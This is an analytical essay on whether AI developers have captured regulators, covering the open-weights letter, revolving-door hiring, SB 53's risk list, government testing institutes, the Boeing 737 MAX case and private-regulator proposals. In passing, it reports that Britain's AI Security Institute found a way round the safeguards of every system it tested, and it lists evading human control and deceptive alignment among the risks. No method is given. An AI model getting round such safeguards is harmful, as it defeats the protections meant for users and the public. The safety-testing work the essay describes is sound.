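The threat of a ban produced an unusually broad alliance. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft and Meta were among the early signatories. The list on Microsoft's website also includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, and Slater put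 the number above 250 in September.

The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let defenders study the same capabilities that attackers use. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect. They wanted public support for computing power and shared datasets, and they opposed sweeping restrictions on distillation.

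Many of these companies would profit from more open models. Forlini points out that such models would bring Nvidia more customers for its chips, and that companies such as Replit, which builds products on other developers' models, want cheap ones. OpenAI may have worried more about giving the government power to decide which models anyone could sell. Microsoft has been less confident elsewhere. Pielemeier and colleagues found that it acknowledges an unresolved tension between security and openness.

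According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Google and OpenAI signed the letter only after people had noticed their absence. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of enthusiasm, and the letter doesn't oblige them to publish their best models. But signing is still some evidence against the theory that closed developers are working together to suppress open ones, because if they wanted a ban, they could have said nothing while the administration considered one.

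Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Amodei wrote in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He said a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

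Masnick wrote in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Interconnects, a newsletter whose publisher signed the letter, had already called Anthropic's campaign against Chinese developers the definition of regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain a lot if the government banned the companies it accused. The criticism is strongest on distillation. Amodei has a security argument for stopping it, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's product from cheaper imitations. Interconnects also complains that Anthropic has published little technical evidence for its accusations.

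The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This condition would make the exemption less useful for shutting out competitors, but it would also put pressure on evaluators to approve releases that nobody could reverse.

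The effect of Amodei's neutral-sounding proposal for mandatory testing would depend on what evaluators assume. Suppose two models have identical abilities. If evaluators test the closed one with its monitoring and refusals in place and the open one with its safeguards removed, only the closed one may pass. That result would be fair if the closed developer's protections work, but the test would become an entry barrier if evaluators took the developer's word for it. They would need to attack a closed model's safeguards as hard as they attack an open model's.

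American tests would also have limited reach. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that the United States could make passing them a condition of access to its market. That would affect Moonshot's sales, but criminals could still download the weights elsewhere, which is the same reasoning Amodei uses against a ban. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. Until it does, a strict American test could stop Meta, but not Moonshot, from publishing a dangerous model.

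## How developers' descriptions of risk shape regulators' thinking

Rules for testing AI models must specify what to test for, and officials learn about many of the dangers from the companies that build the models. Critics say this lets developers shape the law without lobbying for any particular clause. Such influence is hard to prove because officials who have absorbed a company's view of the problem will sincerely describe it as their own.

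### How bank regulators came to think like bankers

The best account of cognitive capture comes from finance. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American regulators spent two decades giving banks much of what they wanted, which helped to cause the crisis that began in 2007. He thought self-interest explained only part of it. Many regulators seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public, and Kwak argued that people form such beliefs partly through identity, status and relationships.

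People trust members of their own group more, even when an experimenter assigns the groups at random. Bank regulators had good reason to identify with bankers, since so many people worked for both sides during their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An employee of the institution's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

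People also defer to those with high status, even when the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, participants offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, though the researchers had picked the stars more or less at random. Bankers had money and glamour, and famous economists, including Nobel laureates, endorsed their mathematical models of risk. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between these new models and a crude old rule that everyone knew was wrong.

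People find it harder to act against someone they meet regularly. Early in 2011 the head of one financial regulator estimated that over 90 percent of the agency's 475 recent meetings on new rules were with large institutions and corporations. Consumer groups had campaigned hard while Congress was debating the reforms behind those rules, but they lacked the staff to keep visiting agencies afterwards.

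Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove these pressures decided a policy, because a regulator could have reached the same view by sound reasoning. The pressures also don't always favour industry. He contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who want to protect the environment.

### People who have worked on both sides

The government institutes that test AI models need staff who understand them, and many of those people have worked for developers. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That August, the US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly,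 the institute's director at the time, joined Anthropic the following year.

These researchers may identify with AI safety, a field whose members move between companies, governments and non-profits, rather than with any employer. A tester from that background might readily accept the field's view of which dangers matter most, but might also be tougher on a careless company than an ordinary civil servant would be, much like the environmentalists at the EPA.

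Developers also recruit from government. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes Cédric O, a former high-level French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

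Recent hires have mostly concerned national security. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, including one to its board, and OpenAI at least three. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had left as Army Secretary two months earlier. In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology, who said that such hires strengthen OpenAI's relationship with the government and its business with government agencies.

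The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, sees this hiring as deliberate. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), it argues that such hires help the industry get what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". The group also maintains a list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026).

Some of these moves have more innocent explanations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers want former intelligence officers because foreign spies are targeting the companies. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. Driscoll's move is poor evidence of cognitive capture because his job was to run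 the Army, not to regulate AI companies. Kelly's is more relevant because she ran the body that tested her future employer's models, but nobody has shown that the move affected her decisions while she ran it.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts: two with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with Europeans. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI.

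| Channel | Interviews naming it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies hold workshops for policymakers on which harms matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data and publicise flattering examples |
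| Status | 7 | Executives present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or speaking invitations too small for ethics rules to catch |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies send comments to the same consultation |

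The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door mattered yet. Several expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce.

The interviews support some of Kwak's account. One European said politicians want to be near "the cool tech CEO", and an American economist described an executive whose many friendships gave his company a bigger voice. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks. Most interviewees didn't think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence.

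Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers to entry don't matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, though, described something close to entry-barrier capture, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

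The numbers in the table are counts of interviews and don't measure influence. Experts in 15 interviews can agree that companies try to set the agenda without knowing how often they succeed. Seeing a list of channels probably led the experts to name more of them. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, who might have offered a more charitable explanation. The interviews took place before Congress, California or New York had passed any of the measures now in dispute. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that capture has already happened.

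### Safety research as a reason to wait

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety research can influence the law. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Privacy technologies can help a company avoid a legal duty, while evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases can persuade legislators that less law is needed.

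Some developers have promised to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Critics argue that describing the tests as rigorous makes these voluntary promises look adequate, while describing the science of testing as immature makes binding rules look premature. They add that when governments and universities then work on better tests, their involvement makes the promises more credible still. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to help develop the same science.

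Companies also pay for some of the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has funded university work on evaluating language models. Such grants can have an effect without changing anyone's opinion because, as the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, a company can support people who already agree with it.

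Yew and Judge's most suggestive example concerns Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from an AI that judges its answers against written principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules. No training method can ensure that, so officials apparently mistook the technique's aim for its result. However, an archive unit doesn't regulate AI companies, and the paper gives no comparable example from an agency that does.

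Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail, and a developer can consistently call tests useful but too immature to put in a statute. California more or less took Amodei's advice by requiring developers to have frameworks but letting them choose the tests. But it also made the frameworks binding. If the companies published them to keep regulation voluntary, they instead gave legislators a basis for a law.

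Regulators can become dependent on developers even under a demanding law. One proposal would have each developer submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that regulators who only review such arguments may rely more on industry for information and develop less expertise than regulators who have to specify adequate safety practices themselves.

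### Whose list of dangers became law

The most specific charge is that developers' interest in catastrophic capabilities determined which harms the law covers and which tests count. An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies steer attention toward some uses of AI and away from others, such as policing and surveillance. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says the US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements showed the government following "industry-centered expertise".

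Readers can check this against SB 53, which the table compares with the frameworks that three developers had in force when the legislature passed the bill in September 2025.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Threshold | Threshold for chemical and biological; the others under study | Threshold | Covered if the model gives expert-level help |
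| Cyberattacks | Under study | Threshold | Threshold | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading human control | No separate threshold | Under study | Tracked as deceptive alignment | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without human oversight | No | No | No | Covered |
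| Mass persuasion | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Added later in September | Not listed |
| Discrimination, addiction and loss of skills | No | No | No | Not listed |

Most of the risks on the law's list had already appeared in the companies' frameworks, and autonomous crime is the only one missing from all three. SB 53 also counts only harm from a single incident. A model that helped employers unfairly reject a million applicants would therefore fall outside it, and a developer that had carefully tested for such bias would have nothing to report under this part of the law.

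But legislators changed the list, adding serious crimes and leaving out automated AI research, which all three companies tracked. They also set a lower bar for harm. OpenAI's framework covered thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Concern about catastrophes did not stop legislators from noticing other harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

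Rules against present harms have since had a harder time. Colorado postponed its law in 2025, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, while SB 53 took effect on schedule. This difference fits the charge, but a simpler explanation is that rules on hiring or lending software affect employers and banks as well as AI developers, so many more companies have a reason to fight them.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model series from 2022 to 2025 for keywords about risk. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, while weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. The clearest gap was in harms to users' minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills through overreliance on AI. Academic research had the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025,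 ten dealt with cognitive or mental health, and none of those examined loss of skills.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics neglect these harms partly because industry has captured their field, but they admit that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. They also list legal compliance, since companies work on the harms that the law already covers. Laws can therefore influence companies too, but that can't explain the overlap in SB 53, because the frameworks came before it.

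### Where the fear of catastrophe came from

The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is older than today's AI companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The founders of these companies mostly took the idea from academics, but the companies then did much to spread it and turned it into tests and thresholds that legislators could use.

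Developers have also never agreed about the risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that executives who oppose regulation use their technical prestige in the same way, telling policymakers that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. An official who defers to industry experts could end up believing either side.

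Companies also regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and this argument probably did more to shape American policy in 2025 than the fear of catastrophe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. If officials have absorbed a company's way of thinking, this belief is at least as good an example as the fear of catastrophe, and it leads to corrosive capture.

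The Trump administration at first rejected the language of safety. In June 2025 it removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Less than a year later, it assigned the renamed institute to review models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By then the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

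That reversal looks more like learning than capture, at least for hacking, because officials could watch the model find flaws instead of relying on the developer's word. They have much less direct evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, so their views on those risks still depend heavily on which tests the developer chooses and how it describes the results.

### The charge against philanthropic funders

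Some critics think that wealthy donors who fear an AI catastrophe, rather than developers, have captured policy by paying for the experts who advise on it. The R Street Institute doesn't mention donors, but it describes how this might work, with safety advocates meeting lawmakers repeatedly and changing how they understand an unfamiliar subject, "legitimizing certain problem framings and marginalizing alternative perspectives". This is close to Kwak's point about relationships, with advocates in place of bankers.

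The evidence about funding comes mainly from Politico. In October 2023 it reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was backing the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to report on their most powerful models.

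The donors also had ties to one of the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. In 2024, he wrote a paper in favour of the "if-then commitments" that company frameworks are based on. The two groups are less clearly separate here than in Yandle's story, where the Baptists and the bootleggers were different people with no need to meet.

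This is good evidence of access and influence over the agenda in 2023. It is weaker evidence of capture, which Carpenter and Moss define as the work of the regulated industry, because a donor who wants stricter rules for AI companies is not usually acting on those companies' behalf. The influence also didn't last well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which many of the same advocates supported, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

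Companies have used the same method. Politico also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If paying for a legislator's adviser is a form of capture, then both programmes are examples of it.

Even research on capture depends on some of this money. Kevin Wei led the interview study while he was a fellow at RAND, and RAND's supporters funded it through gifts. Its findings don't obviously favor those donors, but the study covered only the influence of companies, not that of other interest groups.

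## Technical knowledge inside companies as a reason to let them define safety practice

Officials who learn about AI from the companies that build it may come to think as those companies do. But they have to learn about it somewhere, and the people who trained a model usually know it best. The most serious case for letting developers define safety practice rests on this information asymmetry:

1. Good safety rules require knowledge of how companies train their models and of what unreleased models can do.
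2. Only developers have that knowledge.
3. Governments can't acquire it quickly enough.
4. Developers should therefore define safe practice.

Few people defend the whole argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts much of it and doubts that traditional regulators can adapt fast enough, but he would assign oversight to private bodies rather than to the developers.

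### What a rule-writer needs to know

Some rules need knowledge from inside the companies. A legislator who wants developers to test whether a model could help make biological weapons has to know what such a test can detect. A threshold based on last year's models may be useless by the time it takes effect. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 proved far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the think tank IFP, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

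Other rules require much less technical knowledge. California and New York could require incident reports and forbid misleading statements without knowing how anyone trains a model. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 about how to keep AI rules useful as the technology changes. The experts largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical detail. Hardly any of them worked in industry, so the panel may have undervalued what companies know.

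### Access, skill and authority

The claim that only developers have the necessary knowledge confuses access to the systems with skill in testing them. Developers control access to unreleased models, but a law can require them to grant it. The European Commission can already demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

People outside the companies also have relevant technical skill. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested. The US government knows far more about nuclear weapons than any developer, and Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to find out whether Claude would reveal dangerous information. Developers still have the advantage of knowing their own models. A model's performance depends heavily on the tools and instructions that people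 give it, so an outsider who doesn't know the model well may underestimate what it can do.

Neither access nor skill gives anyone the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a new model would earn the developer $6 billion and give customers another $2 billion in benefits, but would also carry a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on average the release would leave society $2 billion worse off.

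The developer's own calculation gives a different result. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, even if a court makes it pay everything it has. Its expected loss is therefore $5 billion, and it gains by releasing the model. Better engineers wouldn't solve this problem, because the company has made no technical mistake. It would be deciding for people who bear much of the risk and get little of the profit.

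### What companies tell regulators in public

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, which works because a firm submits more information than officials and rival groups can keep up with. If AI companies were doing this, their written comments to federal agencies would be an obvious place to look for it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files where agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and help classify them, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

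| Commenter | All sources cited, compared with businesses | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times, with wide uncertainty |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

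A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave the formal legal evidence to the associations that represent them.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do this more than others, as food companies had done in public health consultations. Self-citation was common, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of it, and only ten of those were businesses. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write that businesses refer most often to their own research, which doesn't fit the paper's figures. About 16 percent of the research works that businesses cited were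 their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Businesses did differ from other commenters in that nearly two-thirds of the research they cited from their own staff consisted of preprints, which no journal had reviewed.

Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A developer that describes an unpublished test result may give an agency more information than a professor who cites thirty sources, even though the developer has nothing to cite. The method also detects self-citation less reliably on websites than in research articles, so it may miss companies that cite their own blog posts. The "business" category includes every kind of company that commented, and only a few are frontier developers. The dockets also leave out private meetings, where a company's technical staff can explain a problem to officials with no opponent present, and they don't show what the agencies did with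 the evidence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

The study is still good evidence that businesses aren't overwhelming agencies with technical literature, at least in public. In AI, companies seem more likely to do the opposite and influence regulators by withholding what they know. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned withholding information far more often than overloading officials with it. If companies are withholding information, they are partly responsible for the gap between their knowledge and the regulator's, which makes that gap a poor reason to give them more authority.

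### What governments can test now

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as government technical bodies without regulatory powers. It found their closeness to industry productive but said it might affect their impartiality. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

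| Body | Staff and budget | What it tests | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, in unclassified tests | Voluntary agreements |
| National Security Agency, United States | No public figure for this work | Cyber capabilities, in classified tests | Up to 30 days, from developers that take part |
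| AI Security Institute, Britain | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Dangerous capabilities, misuse and safeguards | Voluntary |
| AI Office, European Union | About 40 people in its AI safety unit | Compliance with the AI Act | Legal powers, but the Act generally exempts testing before release |

CAISI's budget is very small for its task. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. A temporary loan brought the centre's funding to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would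 cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

These are small sums for a government, so if it lacks the knowledge, that is mostly because it hasn't paid for it. Salaries are a harder problem, since the usual federal pay scale stops at about $195,000 and a good researcher can earn several times that at a developer. But Britain has built a much larger team, which suggests that enough people will accept less money for this work.

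Money doesn't guarantee access either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will arrange voluntary agreements with developers. CAISSI could assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

Britain's institute depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Less than three weeks later, the administration reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*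 (The Straits Times, 2026). The institute's technical skill was the same throughout, but it had no right to see the models.

Government testers may also be unable to speak freely. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while supporters of the change think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CAISI must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is in tension with its job of judging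 that technology's dangers.

The National Security Agency's tests are even more secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The voluntary testing framework that the administration finished in August is also still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the autumn the administration refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is reasonable to keep a dangerous hacking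 technique secret, but hiding who decides, and by what procedure, mainly prevents outsiders from finding out whether the companies influenced the process.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long faced the same asymmetry. It can't employ enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

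Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the change, and key certification engineers at the agency later said they hadn't known about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

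An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The people acting for the FAA were Boeing employees, and in an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

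Missing information explains only part of the failure, because a regulator can have the knowledge and authority to act and still make a bad decision. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

American airlines became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation deserves some credit too. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf. Boeing's engineers did need to do much of the work, but it was a mistake to let the FAA's own understanding become too limited for it to recognize their errors.

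AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA wrote the safety standards for the 737 MAX and could refuse to certify it. Under California's SB 53, a developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can't block a release.

### Using companies' knowledge without giving them the decision

Mandatory disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and California, New York and the EU already require some. The Boeing case suggests also requiring developers to tell the regulator when they change a model significantly after testing it, and to hand over unfavourable test results along with the summary. But disclosure works badly if nobody in government can interpret it, and a company can't disclose the results of a test it chose not to run.

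Governments therefore need some tests of their own. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a federal programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But government tests aren't always independent of industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that CAISSI's partner for a new chemistry benchmark, DualChem, was the data company Scale. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may be excellent, but a government that uses it to judge Meta's models should have someone else check it.

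Independent experts could assess the classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do this. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money as a company's own auditors do. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and could delay a model's release, but the experts could review the tests themselves before any particular model arrives.

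### Competing private regulators

A more ambitious idea is to license several private regulators and let them compete. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, proposed this with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2019. The government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, and each company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Competition might encourage regulators to invent better tests and pay enough to attract people who understand the technology.

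Ball proposes a voluntary version in which a developer could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government had authorised. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several such bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

Private regulators need a reason to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study how a government should pay them. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions.

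Suppose that good tests cost a regulator $1 million more per company than it earns in fees, while a careless regulator breaks even and detects nothing. If the government pays a bounty of $3 million for every unsafe company a regulator catches, careful testing still loses money. Companies that face a careful regulator behave safely, so it collects no bounties and loses $1 million on each company, while the careless regulator still breaks even and its companies take risks.

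Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have detected. A careful regulator then earns $3 million and keeps $2 million after its costs. A careless one earns nothing, provided that the government discovers what it missed. Carefulness pays when:

chance that the government discovers a miss × payment > extra cost of good tests

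If the government discovers only a quarter of the misses, the careless regulator keeps its $3 million three times out of four, so it earns $2.25 million on average, slightly more than the careful one. Bova and colleagues therefore stress that governments would still have to monitor AI companies closely themselves.

The model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the most obvious danger, that companies will shop for a lenient one. American mortgage lenders did this before the financial crisis. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest, switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for lighter supervision and was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision.

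Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the protection from lawsuits would still make a lenient regulator especially valuable, because a developer could gain legal immunity while changing little. Assigning developers to regulators at random would stop them from seeking out lenient ones, but it would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The government could instead let companies choose their regulator, then withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed too much. To do that fairly, it would need people who can test frontier models well enough to know what the regulator missed, and governments now struggle to hire such people.

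## How to tell capture from ordinary industry influence

Governments that can't hire enough people to test AI models will keep consulting the companies that build them. Those companies will influence safety rules even without regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show more than influence, which few accusers have done in the case of AI.

### Carpenter's three requirements

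The clearest test comes from the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

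They say an accuser who lacks one of these should be careful not to overstate the evidence. They also define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", so one bad clause would not be enough.

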